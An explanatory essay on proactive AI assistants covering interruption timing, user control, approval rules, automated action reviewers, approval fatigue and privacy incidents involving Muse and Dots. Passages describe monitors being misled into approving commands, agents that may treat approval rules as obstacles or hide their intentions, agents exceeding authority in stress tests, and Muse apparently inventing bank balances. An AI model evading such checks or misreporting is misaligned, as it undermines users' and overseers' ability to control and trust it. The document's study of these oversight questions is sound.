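The speaker asked some questions at random and others when its camera detected movement. Students said yes to 60% of the questions that followed movement and 51% of the random ones, so movement alone was only slightly better than random timing. The kind of movement mattered much more. Students said yes 96% of the time when they were coming in, 82% when they were changing activities, and 35% when they were leaving. A speaker that asked a question after any movement would often interrupt people on their way out.

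Changes of activity made a particularly large difference when students were working or studying. They said yes to only 18% of questions asked at random times during this work, but to 73% of those the speaker asked at a change of activity, such as when they sat down to study. The 73% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 41 answers, but it fits the research on breakpoints.

The students' answers aren't enough to determine when a speaker should talk, because the question wasn't about a particular message. Cha and colleagues told the students to imagine a useful service that would take several turns of conversation, such as reordering groceries. Someone hurrying out the door would reasonably refuse that conversation but might be very glad to hear "It's about to rain," because it's their last chance to take an umbrella.

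Asking permission also interrupts people. The question sometimes woke sleeping students, and in a pilot test one person was so startled that they thought the recording had captured their reaction. The researchers added a soft chime before the question, and participants preferred this.

People can also misjudge their own availability. Kim (2019) warns that drivers may say now is a good time when it isn't safe, because they tend to overestimate how well they can drive. A car assistant would need to consider the traffic as well as the driver's answer.

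### A speaker that held messages back

*Building Proactive Voice Assistants* (Miksik, Munasinghe and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2018 prototype that delivered actual messages. The prototype, a small robot with cameras, microphones and a moving head, read out emails, calendar reminders, headlines and traffic news. The researchers tested it with 20 people in a London laboratory furnished as a living room, where participants watched film clips, read or talked to one another.

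In one mode, the robot announced each message as soon as it arrived. In the other, it ranked messages by importance, grouped some together, and took account of who was in the room and what they were doing. It held personal messages until the participant was alone. Both modes delivered the same number of messages, 12 in a 20-minute session and 26 in a 40-minute one.

Participants noticed little difference between the modes when updates were infrequent, but when there were many, they strongly preferred the mode that grouped and ranked them. One participant said of the immediate mode, "too many updates, barely had time to think". This is a hard test, because 26 messages in 40 minutes is far more than a sensible assistant would read aloud. The grouped mode changed the order, grouping and privacy of messages as well as their timing, so participants may have preferred it for reasons other than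 timing.

The robot sometimes raised its head, turned toward the person and lit up for about two seconds before speaking. Most participants liked this. When it spoke without the movement, some missed the beginning of the message. The movement gave people time to turn their attention to the robot, much as the chime did in the dormitories, but neither signal let people postpone the message. Several participants asked for a way to pause or skip updates.

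People may be more open to smart speakers that start conversations than these complaints suggest. In an online survey, *May I Interrupt?*, people gave surprisingly positive ratings to eight examples of speakers doing this, though they also raised privacy concerns. But they only read about the interruptions, so their ratings may not reflect how disruptive a real one would be.

### An assistant for programmers

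Programming is a useful test of timing because the assistant can see the work and researchers can check the result. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, built a chat assistant that offered suggestions while people wrote code. It waited until the programmer had been inactive for five seconds and at least 20 seconds had passed since the last suggestion or chat. If the programmer started typing before the suggestions were ready, the assistant didn't show them. It offered help immediately when someone ran code that produced an error, since they had already stopped writing to look at the result.

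Each suggestion first appeared as a single line that the programmer could expand or ignore. This combines two of McFarlane's methods, because the assistant chooses when to show the line and the programmer chooses when to read the rest.

In the experiment, 65 students each spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. The basic version showed suggestions, and the preview version could also show how a suggestion would change the student's code. The persistent version cut the 20-second wait to five seconds, showed five suggestions at a time instead of three, and left out some of the model's instructions.

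| Version | Increase in tests passed | Preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 18% | 90% |
| With preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

Students passed more tests with every proactive version than with ordinary chat, but fewer than half of those who used the persistent version preferred it. Many called it distracting or annoying. They opened more suggestions per task than students with the basic version (9.5 compared with 6.4) and copied fewer (2.1 compared with 3.1), but neither difference was statistically significant. As in the experiment by Mark and colleagues, the amount of work people completed was a poor indicator of how they felt about being interrupted.

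The experiment can't show that a 20-second wait is better than a five-second one, because the persistent version also changed the number of suggestions and probably their quality. A fairer test would change only the wait.

Proactivity doesn't account for all of the gain in tests passed either, because the proactive assistants could read the students' code, while the ordinary chat assistant saw only what students pasted in. One student called ordinary chat "pretty useless" for this reason. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare the proactive assistant with one that could read the code but waited for a question. The experiment is good evidence that an assistant that sees the work and offers help can be useful for short programming tasks. It is weaker evidence about professional programmers, who may spend hours working to understand a large program and have more to lose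 when a suggestion breaks their concentration.

### When users choose the times

PITCH, the daily-planning agent described earlier, let each student choose the times of its morning and evening check-ins, which is McFarlane's scheduled method. Abbas and colleagues found that students left PITCH's last message unanswered in 109 of the 336 conversations (32.4%), even though scheduling should have avoided the worst moments.

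Bad timing was one reason. One student answered that they were in class. Another, when asked in the evening about the day's tasks, replied that coursework was torturing them. PITCH apologized, then asked whether they had finished tasks 5, 6 and 7. The student answered, "Whatever, I'm too busy to chat or do any reflection". A time that usually suits someone can be bad on a particular day, and a scheduled assistant can't detect this until the person replies.

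PITCH could have recovered by postponing the conversation, but it tended to continue. When a student with a migraine said they would start work once they felt better, PITCH asked them to set aside an hour or two for concentrated work right afterward. It also suggested planning a session after class, and the student then refused. A reply such as "not now" is better evidence of whether someone can be interrupted than most sensors provide, so an assistant should at least act on it.

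PITCH also mistimed its replies within conversations, answering every message immediately even when a student was still typing the rest. About 3% of the students' messages answered an earlier question because PITCH had already moved on. Waiting a few seconds after each message would probably have prevented many of these mix-ups.

Bad timing may not explain all the unanswered messages. Some students may have lost interest or found the questions repetitive, and PITCH kept replying even after people had said goodbye. Five of the 12 students also sent it updates between check-ins, such as "Finished 1.2.4, having lunch now". These students seem to have been happy to talk to PITCH at moments they chose on the day.

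### Urgent news during a meeting

Suppose a user is presenting to clients until 15:00, and at 14:20 their child's school emails to say that the child is ill and needs collecting. This is a bad moment by any measure of interruptibility, but the assistant should interrupt because the message needs action almost immediately, and waiting would leave a sick child at school for another 40 minutes.

The assistant can still make an interruption less disruptive by choosing a suitable form. A vibration on the user's watch and a short message, "School: Maya is ill and needs collecting", would let them decide what to do without reading an email. If they are sharing their computer screen, the assistant should keep the message off it.

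Urgency here means how much the user loses by waiting, which isn't the same as importance. A job offer is very important, but if the user has a week to answer, it can wait until a client meeting ends. An assistant that treats every important message as urgent will interrupt far too many meetings.

The subject of the meeting matters too. Cha and colleagues cite earlier research in which a friend's chat message was disruptive during a meeting, while an email from someone working on the same project could be acceptable. A single score for how busy the user is can't capture this, because the user may be open to one message but not another at the same moment.

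### A trivial tip during idle time

Now suppose the user is lying on the sofa looking at their phone, and the assistant has noticed a new filter in their photo app. Students in the dormitories said yes 92% of the time when they were online or on their phones, so an interruption probably wouldn't bother the user much. But the tip is almost useless, even when the user is free. Knowing how interruptible someone is can help an assistant decide whether to send a message now or later, provided the message is worth sending at all.

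An assistant that treats every idle moment as a reason to make contact could become very annoying. People have many such moments in a day, so the user would get the most messages when they are trying to relax.

Idle time is also hard to recognize. A programmer who hasn't touched the keyboard for five seconds may be stuck, but may also be working out the hardest part of the problem. Chen and colleagues assumed that such pauses were probably for planning and treated them as a good time for suggestions. A suggestion then could help a programmer who is looking for ideas but seriously disrupt one who is about to have an idea. Similarly, most resting students were willing to talk, but one who had lain down with a headache wanted to be left alone, and a camera would have shown someone lying on a bed in either case.

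### A speaker in a room with several people

A speaker in a shared room also interrupts people the message doesn't concern. In the dormitories, students said yes 55% of the time when they were alone and 50% when their roommate was there, a surprisingly small difference. But 29 of the 40 students said they would rather not talk when their roommate was asleep, compared with 11 when their roommate was studying.

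These figures describe whether each student was willing to talk, so they don't show how often both were free at once. If two people are each free half the time, and their activities are unrelated, both are free only a quarter of the time. All four members of a family would be free about 6% of the time. The true share would be higher because families often eat or watch television together, but a speaker that waited for everyone to be free would still miss most opportunities. It would also have to weigh competing needs, such as one person's deadline and another's sleep.

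Waiting until the user is alone solves part of the problem. Participants liked that the robot tested by Miksik and colleagues kept personal messages until then, but one noticed that the door was open and people outside could easily listen. The robot also announced, "Looks like we're finally alone", before giving personal updates, which would be awkward for someone in the hallway to overhear.

A silent notification on the user's phone is a better choice for most messages. A smoke alarm is different because everyone in the house needs to hear it immediately, including anyone who is asleep.

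## Telling, asking or acting: what stays under the user's control

After an assistant has found the plumber's invoice and picked a good moment to mention it, it must still choose between telling, asking and acting. The expected-utility rule gives thresholds for this choice, but many people would want a say whatever the result. Researchers were arguing about how much control users should keep well before any assistant could pay a bill.

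### The debate between Shneiderman and Maes

In 1997 Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated at two conferences whether people should operate software themselves or delegate work to it. The magazine *interactions* published the exchange as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*.

Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his name for interfaces in which people act on visible objects, see the result at once and can easily reverse it. Dragging a file into a folder is an example. Users can predict what such an interface will do and are clearly responsible for the outcome. Shneiderman doubted that either would be true if a program guessed what they wanted.

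Maes argued that people had more information and tasks than they could handle by hand, and that many had no computer training. A software agent that knew a person's habits could take over some of the work, even while the person was busy with something else. She didn't expect agents to replace direct manipulation, since people would still need a good interface for whatever they did themselves.

Her own agents already gave users some control. In *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994), Maes described an email agent that watched how a person dealt with messages, predicted what they would do with the next one, and calculated a confidence level for the prediction. The user set two thresholds for that confidence level. Above the "do-it" threshold, the agent handled the message. Between the "tell-me" and "do-it" thresholds, it only suggested what to do.

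Horvitz opened *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* with the dispute between supporters of automated agents and supporters of direct manipulation, and argued that researchers should look for ways to combine the two approaches. His LookOut program did this by filling in an appointment that the user could then correct directly in the ordinary Outlook calendar.

This answer is convincing for a draft appointment, which commits nobody to anything until the user saves it. It is less convincing for an email the assistant has already sent, because the user can no longer change it.

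### Does more initiative mean less control?

Shneiderman's worry can be stated as an argument that an assistant with more initiative must leave its user with less control:

1. Having control over an assistant means deciding what it does and when.
2. An assistant that takes the initiative makes some of those decisions itself.
3. Every decision it makes is one that the user would otherwise have made.
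4. The user can't get the lost control back through settings, approvals or an undo button.

Defining control as control over the assistant leaves out the user's control over their own affairs. Someone who has forgotten an invoice has full control over an assistant that stays silent, but can't do anything to avoid the late fee. A reminder slightly reduces their control over the assistant and considerably increases their control over their own affairs.

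An assistant that takes initiative makes some decisions by definition, but those decisions vary widely. An assistant that only tells the user about a bill chooses what to raise and when. One that pays the bill also decides what happens to the user's money. The second assistant has more autonomy than the first, but no more initiative.

The argument is weakest where it claims that the user would otherwise have made each decision. A user who has forgotten an invoice wasn't going to decide anything about it, so a message about it gives them a decision to make. But if the user was withholding payment until the plumber fixed a leak, an assistant that pays the invoice has overruled them.

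Even an assistant that never acts can influence its user by choosing what to raise. If it brings up ten matters a day, the user may decide each one freely and still spend the day on matters the assistant chose. Khan and colleagues warn of a similar effect in data analysis, where an AI that suggests what to examine next may shape what people notice and how they interpret it.

Whether users can get control back depends on the product. Shneiderman himself later argued, in work on human-centered AI from 2020 onward, that high automation and high human control can go together. One of his examples is the digital camera, which sets the focus and exposure while the photographer decides what to shoot. The photographer can also delete a bad picture without consequence, which isn't true of a bad payment.

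The argument therefore isn't true in general, but it applies when an assistant does something the user wouldn't have chosen and can't reverse.

### Experiments that vary the degree of initiative

Several experiments have tested how people react as an assistant takes more initiative. In *Effects of Proactive Dialogue Strategies on Human-Computer Trust* (2020), Matthias Kraus, Nicolas Wagner and Wolfgang Minker compared four levels: the assistant did nothing until asked, notified the user, made a suggestion, or intervened by itself. People trusted the assistant more when it notified them or made a suggestion than when it intervened. This favors telling and asking over acting, although people's trust can be misplaced.

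In *Better to Ask Than Assume*, a study presented at the CHI conference in 2024, Jeesun Oh and colleagues had participants play a proactive voice assistant in a smart home. This method shows how people think help should sound when they have to offer it themselves. As the title suggests, the researchers advise assistants to ask rather than assume. But people playing the assistant bring a lifetime of experience in other people's homes, and would probably hesitate to close somebody's blinds without asking even if the occupant wouldn't mind.

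The study of SpotMe, the browser extension that could stay silent, ask or help directly, suggests that no single degree of initiative suits every kind of help. In the first round, the researcher playing the assistant corrected a participant's misread percentage without asking, but when the same participant was struggling to understand a chart, the researcher asked whether they wanted help. A user can check a correction against the screen in a second, but an interpretation can replace thinking the user wanted to do. SpotMe therefore had a third group of settings, for the types of support it could offer.

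Khan and colleagues argue that a single control for "how proactive" an assistant should be combines things users may want to set separately. Someone who turns it down to get fewer interruptions may also stop the assistant from following the work, which leaves it with less context when they do want help.

An experiment with recommendation feeds gave the clearest comparison between an assistant that speaks first and one that waits. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, studied people who feel that their feed has become repetitive but can't say what they want instead. One participant said, "I can't search for a hobby I haven't heard of". Xie and Qi's program, RED-REC, examined the feed and might report that 75% of it was food and fashion, and that the person tended to pause on travel posts. It then offered a few options to click, asked at most one further question,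 and gradually mixed in new posts.

In a laboratory study with 28 people, the researchers compared RED-REC with a plain feed, a search box and a chat assistant that waited for the user:

| | RED-REC | Chat that waits |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of content categories explored | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Rating for happy discoveries | 5.72 | 4.31 |
| Median number of characters typed | 0 | 73 |

Participants explored more with less effort, and they didn't report feeling less in control than with the chat that waited for them. With only 28 people, the study could easily have missed a modest drop in how in control they felt. Both authors work for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese company that runs a feed of this kind and would benefit from people exploring more of it.

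RED-REC's way of starting a conversation was also very mild. After a person had scrolled past about 20 posts, a button appeared, and the program explained nothing until they tapped it. It then changed only 20% to 30% of the posts at each refresh. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a program can make an offer without reducing people's sense of control, but it provides no evidence about programs that act without offering first.

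In an earlier round of interviews, Xie and Qi described three versions to 12 people. Nine preferred the one that commented after several minutes of browsing. They saw little point in a version that waited for them to press a button, and one said constant comments would feel like "someone looking over my shoulder". They wanted more initiative when browsing idly on a commute and less when comparing products before buying, so one setting wouldn't have suited the same person all day.

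A sense of control is easier to measure than control itself, and the two can differ. Khan and colleagues cite research in which controls that had no effect on a system still made people feel more powerful. A company could therefore raise its users' sense of control with a slider that does nothing. To find out whether users really have control, researchers have to check whether the assistant behaves differently when the settings change.

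### Four kinds of control

Users can control what an assistant may observe, when it may make contact, what it may do, and how its actions can be undone. Each needs its own settings, because strong control over one can't make up for a lack of control over another.

| Control over | Useful settings | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Choosing which apps and websites it can open | It may remember things it read before the user cut off access |
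| Contact | Quiet hours, limits on frequency, exceptions for urgent news | An urgent message arrives after a trivial one has used up the day's limit |
| Action | Approval rules, blocked actions, spending limits | The user approves without reading |
| Reversal | Drafts, delays, an undo button, a log of past actions | Nobody notices the mistake until it is too late to undo |

Observation settings usually control the future better than the past. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a user can turn off the sharing of memories between ChatGPT and a Dot, but the Dot keeps what it already has. OpenAI also told users that they couldn't view or delete a Dot's individual memories. (What an assistant needs to know in the first place is a larger question.)

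Quiet hours are the simplest control over contact, and they need exceptions. Suppose a user silences the assistant from 22:00 to 7:00, and at 22:05 an airline cancels their 6:30 flight. Without an exception, they hear about it half an hour after the plane should have left. Someone then has to decide what is urgent. Users can leave less of that decision to the assistant by naming cases, such as travel within 24 hours or messages from a child's school.

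A limit on frequency has a similar weakness. An assistant limited to three messages a day can't predict at noon whether something important will come up at four. It could send two routine messages, hold the third in reserve, and put everything else in an evening summary. It makes more sense to limit only routine messages, since people who ask for fewer messages rarely want urgent ones delayed.

Some systems automatically adjust how often they intervene. Khan and colleagues describe a programming assistant, Codellaborator, that intervenes less after a programmer ignores its suggestions. This saves people from having to find a setting, but the system can misjudge what they want. A programmer who is too busy to look at suggestions today may want them tomorrow, and may not realize why they have stopped. A setting the user chose is easier to understand and to change back.

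An explanation helps people use all these settings. "The plumber's invoice is due tomorrow, and I can't find a payment" shows what the assistant looked for, so a user who paid in cash can immediately see the mistake. "This seemed important to you" gives them nothing to check. Users need something to check because, as Khan and colleagues note from earlier research, explanations can make people rely on an AI more without helping them spot its errors. An explanation also doesn't change the assistant by itself, and SpotMe's users had to go to the settings to make it behave differently next time.

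How easily a user can reverse an action depends heavily on the kind of action. Some email services hold an outgoing message for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it. For a payment, the assistant could schedule the money to leave at 17:00 tomorrow, tell the user today, and cancel if they object. This is a compromise between asking and acting, but if the user doesn't reply, the assistant can't tell whether they agree or haven't read the message. The method is therefore reasonable for a small recurring bill but not for a large purchase such as a car.

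Stopping an assistant doesn't undo what it has done. A user can pause or delete a Dot from its profile, or sign it out of websites by clearing the cookies in its browser, but none of these recalls an email it has already sent. An activity log is more useful in that case, because it lets the user find the email and apologize to the recipient.

### Approval rules in Dots and Duet

An approval rule defines which actions an assistant can't take without asking the user first. OpenAI demonstrated the idea with a food order, described in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). A Dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar, and suggests two deliveries with prices. The user picks one, and the Dot prepares the order but waits for the user to approve the purchase before placing it.

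Keverenge's and Xcelcor's accounts of OpenAI's rules describe a rough scale on which the user's involvement rises with the stakes:

| What the Dot wants to do | What the user has to do |
|---|---|
| Read connected apps in the background | Nothing each time, since its tools for this can't change anything |
| Open a website for the first time | Approve it, if they have chosen "Always ask" |
| Sign in with a saved login | Approve it once, after which the Dot stays signed in until the session expires |
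| Make a payment or a booking | Approve it |
| Change a password or transfer money | Take over and do it themselves |

Users can add Custom Rules that require approval for other actions or block them. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes this as letting people define what a Dot can do on its own.

These rules would let a Dot find the plumber's invoice without asking. If the plumber takes cards online, the Dot could fill in the payment page and wait for the user's approval. If the plumber wants a bank transfer, the user has to make it. A transfer is usually harder to get back than a card payment of the same amount.

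The rule for sign-ins deserves more attention than its middle position on the scale suggests, because a user who approves a login so that the Dot can look up one order also lets it return to that account until the session ends. The other rules still apply there, but changing a delivery address is neither a payment nor a password change, so whether the Dot asks first may depend on a Custom Rule that the user never thought to write. Xcelcor sensibly advises starting with a website where a mistake would do little harm.

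Anthropic says Duet "checks with you before it acts on your behalf." Anthropic also uses an automated classifier, a separate program that allows or blocks each of Duet's actions. Another classifier checks messages for leaks of sensitive information, because an assistant that reads someone's email and writes to other people could easily pass on something private. OpenAI also describes a separate check before Dots act.

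### What a separate automated check adds

The two companies developed these checks for their programming agents, where they have published the most detail. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands without asking. Before Codex acts outside the sandbox, a system called Auto-review uses a second model to check the proposed action against the user's request and the security policy, and to consider its likely consequences.

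Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain why a second model should decide whether an action goes ahead. The first model has learned to finish tasks, so it may treat an approval rule as another obstacle. The second model only has to judge the action.

Ten thousand actions from inside OpenAI illustrate the effect of Auto-review. Codex carried out 9,280 of them in the sandbox. Without Auto-review, the remaining 720 would each have interrupted a person. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After 4 of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, so it had to stop and ask a person only 3 times.

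In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far, for example by deleting something permanently, and 99.3% of attacks that used hidden instructions to try to take over the agent. Trębacz and colleagues still warn against treating it as a guarantee. Testers misled it into approving commands, and an agent deliberately hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request.

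This kind of check is also harder to apply to proactive assistants. Auto-review allows some risky actions because the user explicitly requested them, and blocks others because they go beyond the request. When a Dot or Duet starts work by itself, there is no request to compare the action with, so the reviewer has to rely on general instructions such as "help me keep on top of my bills", which fit many possible actions.

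An automated check for harm can approve a harmless action that the user doesn't want. For example, paying a plumber's genuine invoice looks safe, and the check has no grounds to block it unless it has information about the leak. Such a check is therefore a good replacement for asking the user whether an action is dangerous, but not for asking whether they want it.

### Approving without reading

Approval rules only protect people who read what they approve. Every request interrupts the user, and someone who receives dozens a day may start approving them automatically, without paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

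The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose users approve 97% of requests for permission. Most of these requests are for safe, routine commands, and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see whether users refuse it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 paid testers who each saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command while working on programming tasks. The researchers had changed only the text, so approving the request did nothing. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

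The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests. Human review also added very little to the automated check, which stopped 937 of the commands on its own. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943, only 6 more.

These testers had less reason to be careful than most people because they were working in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic was also explaining its decision to stop asking by default, which its results support. But the low stakes do not explain as easily its finding that attention falls over a session, because they were the same at the beginning and the end.

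People catch more threats when they are looking for them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports on a game in which players judged AI agents' requests to run commands. Across 40,000 plays, they missed a third of the threats, even though they were paying attention and had nothing else to do. Anthropic's testers missed a far larger share, but they judged a different set of requests, and the game's creator accepts that several of the game's requests were ambiguous because players lacked the necessary context.

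Automated checks can also do much worse than 89%. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of an earlier version of Anthropic's check, using tasks in which the agent might exceed its authority. The check missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, or 81%, and wrongly blocked about a fifth of the acceptable ones. Anthropic's testers had faced clearly dangerous commands. Judging whether an ordinary-looking action exceeds what somebody authorized is much harder, and a proactive assistant has to make that judgment most often.

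What the assistant asks about seems to matter, as well as how often it asks. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Part of the gap may be because plans are wrong more often. But a plan also describes the work in terms the user understands and cares about, and it arrives before the agent has done anything. "Pay the plumber $240 for the kitchen tap?" is closer to a plan than to a line of code, so people may read it more carefully than these experiments suggest.

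Early accounts of Dots offer examples rather than measurements. In a story Reynar repeats from OpenAI, a tester's Dot noticed a forgotten invoice, and the tester approved a finished document. He could read it in a minute and had good reason to check it, since it went to a client under his name. OpenAI chose to publicize this example, which shows approval at its best. It doesn't show how carefully the same tester would read the twentieth request of a busy afternoon.

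Too many permission requests can also leave people with less protection than a few would. Trębacz and colleagues say that frustrated programmers switched Codex to a mode with no restrictions, or wrote rules that allowed far too much. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission requests turned off. A household user who tires of approving every grocery order could likewise tell the assistant to stop asking about anything.

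Anthropic has responded by letting its automated check make most of these decisions. In October 2026 it announced that this would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. People then see a request only when something unusual has happened, so they have more reason to read it.

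### Standing permission

Users can also reduce the number of requests by giving standing permission for a class of actions. Instead of approving a payment every month, they could tell the assistant, "Pay the water company without asking if the bill is under $80, and tell me afterward."

An approval request protects the user only if they are paying attention when it arrives, whereas a payment limit of $80 works even if they are asleep, provided that ordinary code enforces it. If the permission also allows only one payment a month and the user reads each report before the next bill, a mistake can cost them at most $80 before they have a chance to stop it.

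If a user lets an assistant make a payment "if the price seems reasonable", the permission relies on the assistant's judgment, even if the rest of it sounds precise. Code can't check that condition the way it can check the payee, the amount and the date.

The danger is that people will give permissions that are too broad. Some of OpenAI's own staff allowed Codex to run every command beginning with "python". Python is a general programming language, so this seemingly narrow rule covers almost anything a computer can do. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule to let commands through. Claude Code's automated check now ignores the broadest of these rules. A household assistant could similarly respond to "just deal with my bills" by asking for a list of companies and a maximum amount.

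Narrow permissions also need banks, shops and websites that support them. In a comment about human assistants quoted in *gpt agent is standing by*, Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, observed that existing systems offer little between full access, which would let an assistant defraud you, and access too limited to be useful. A shop's website generally can't allow a login to reorder printer ink but not to buy a television, so the assistant's maker has to enforce that limit and the user has to trust that it does.

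An assistant could suggest permissions itself. After the user has approved six water bills in a row, it might offer to pay the next one automatically. Maes's email agent gained confidence in much the same way, by tracking what its user did. But if the user has stopped reading the requests, six approvals are poor evidence that they want the bills paid. Before making the offer, the assistant should at least show the six amounts together, so that the user can notice if one was twice the usual size.

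Permissions can also go out of date. A user who authorized payments to a plumber in March may be disputing the plumber's work by June. An expiry date helps, and so does treating the permission as allowing payments rather than requiring them. If the assistant has seen an angry email about a leak, it should ask before paying, even if the permission still lets it pay without asking.

Standing permission works best for small, frequent actions that follow a pattern, such as paying utility bills. Without it, these actions would generate most of the requests for approval. Large and unusual actions, such as paying a builder's deposit, are rare enough that asking about each one causes little fatigue.

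Sending email in the user's name is harder because it is frequent and difficult to undo. Users who must approve every message soon do so out of habit, while a general permission could let the assistant promise a client a discount the user never intended to offer. The assistant could instead collect its drafts and present them together at a time the user chooses, when they are more likely to read each one. Replies would go out a few hours later, and the assistant would still need to ask separately about anything urgent.

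## What the assistant must know, and when that feels intrusive

Approval rules limit what an assistant does, but an assistant that only reads data and sends reminders can still upset its user. An unrequested message can interrupt the user, though good timing makes it less disruptive. It can also intrude by revealing or using something the user didn't expect the assistant to know.

Ma (2026), in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, describes an example Reuters found in Meta's internal posts. Muse reminded an employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The employee called this an extreme privacy violation and said she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps".

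If her sister was waiting for an answer, the reminder was accurate and perhaps useful. Her objection was that Muse knew about the message at all, so sending the reminder at a better moment wouldn't have addressed it.

How intrusive a message feels is a poor guide to what the assistant has read, though. Another employee was asking Muse about tides and weather for fishing when it added that he had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. The message was alarming because it looked as if Muse had read his bank accounts. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team said that in such cases Muse seemed to be making things up, and that what it made up tended to involve uncomfortable subjects such as money and security.

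An assistant that reads everything may still seem discreet if it never mentions what it has learned. A company that judged privacy by counting complaints could therefore improve its results by training the assistant to hide what it knows.

Meta said its employees test different versions of Muse from the public one, partly to help it develop privacy safeguards. It called the cases isolated incidents, according to *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026).

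### What one invoice reminder requires

Suppose an assistant writes, unprompted, "The plumber's $240 invoice is due tomorrow, and I can't find a payment." If the user had asked about the invoice, the assistant could have gone to one email. Without a request, it needs several sources, each containing far more than the fact it is looking for.

| Source | What the assistant needs | What else it sees |
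|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | The amount and the due date | Everything else people send the user, including medical and family news |
| Bank accounts | Whether the user has paid | Salary, debts, donations and shopping |
| Sent email and texts | Whether the user is disputing the work | Private conversations |
| Calendar | A good moment before the deadline | Whom the user meets, and when |
| Earlier reminders | Whether it has already mentioned the bill | What the user tends to forget or ignore |

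If the user gets 40 emails a day and has 30 days to pay, the invoice is one of about 1,200 emails that arrive in that time. A simple filter can discard the newsletters, but it has to examine each message first.

The last part of the reminder, "I can't find a payment", requires the most access. A missing payment leaves no record, so the assistant has to check every account the user might have paid from. The same goes for other omissions, such as a form the user never returned.

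Giving the assistant less access leads to more interruptions. Suppose ten invoices are about to fall due and the user has already paid seven. An assistant that can see the bank account sends three reminders, while one that can't sends ten, including seven useless ones. Users can't fully avoid both unnecessary reminders and loss of privacy, and some will reasonably accept the extra reminders to keep their finances private.

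Giving an assistant wide access can be worthwhile. Radochia (2026) reports in *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots* that he asked Muse to scan his email for anything important he had missed, and it found several items. He also chose how often it scanned and messaged him. Because he had asked for the scans, a reminder about an email was unlikely to surprise him the way the Signal reminder surprised the Meta employee.

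### What Muse connects to and remembers

Meta's *Introducing Muse* explains that users can let Muse read their email without letting it send any. Muse can also use passwords and payment methods without seeing them. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centers that no other user's agent can reach.

Muse isn't unusual in requesting this much access. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) notes that both assistants can use emails, logins and calendar events, and that some agents also report phone notifications.

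Notifications are a particular problem because one permission can let an app read notifications from many others. Signal's encryption stops outsiders from reading a message on its way to the phone, but the phone may then display the text in a notification. An app with notification access can read it there, even if the user never connected that app to Signal.

This may explain the Signal reminder. A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that Android users have to opt in before any app can read their notifications. But one of the employee's colleagues found that his Muse had this permission by default. Even if the employee opted in, she could have agreed to a general phone setting without realizing that it included her sister's messages.

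Muse also has a long-term memory. Meta says it can act on details the user mentioned only once, such as a friend's dietary restrictions when the user is planning a dinner party. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined Muse's internal instructions and found that it keeps much more. Every hour, Muse updates pages about the user and about people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read. The pages cover how people met, what they have argued about, and "tensions and alliances" within a group of friends. Muse also tries to infer goals that the user has "not said out loud", and reviews the day's conversations every night.

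Meta didn't dispute these findings. It told TIME that Muse remembers what matters to a user, including what the user chooses to share about other people, so that it can be a helpful assistant. Users can read and export Muse's files, which is more openness than most companies offer. TIME doubted that most users know they can do this.

There is a reasonable case for remembering so much, because nobody can say in advance which details will be useful. A host planning a seating chart, for example, would want to know that two of the guests have fallen out. But if Muse learned about the quarrel from an email about something else, neither the user nor the guests chose to have it recorded. If Muse remembered only the facts the user had asked it to keep, it would miss some helpful connections but surprise the user far less often.

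### Did Muse read a journalist's texts?

In September 2026 Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, reported that Muse had read private messages on his Mac without permission. Meta denied it. Its communications chief, Andy Stone, said Muse could read messages on a Mac only if the user had turned on both a Messages connector and Full Disk Access, a setting that lets an app open protected files.

IT之家's *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026), a Chinese news report on the dispute, lists the steps that David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs described. The user grants Full Disk Access and confirms it in the Mac's settings, and the Muse app restarts. The user can choose a level of access to Messages only after that. Singleton said even a bug in Muse couldn't get around the Mac's protection. But Aten said Full Disk Access was off when Muse read his messages.

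Reece (2026), an independent developer, tested part of Meta's answer. *Muse privacy and trust* describes how he added code to his own Mac app to open the Messages database, and the Mac blocked it. He then tried to reach the database through another program that might already have access. This triggered a permission prompt, which he thinks Aten would have noticed.

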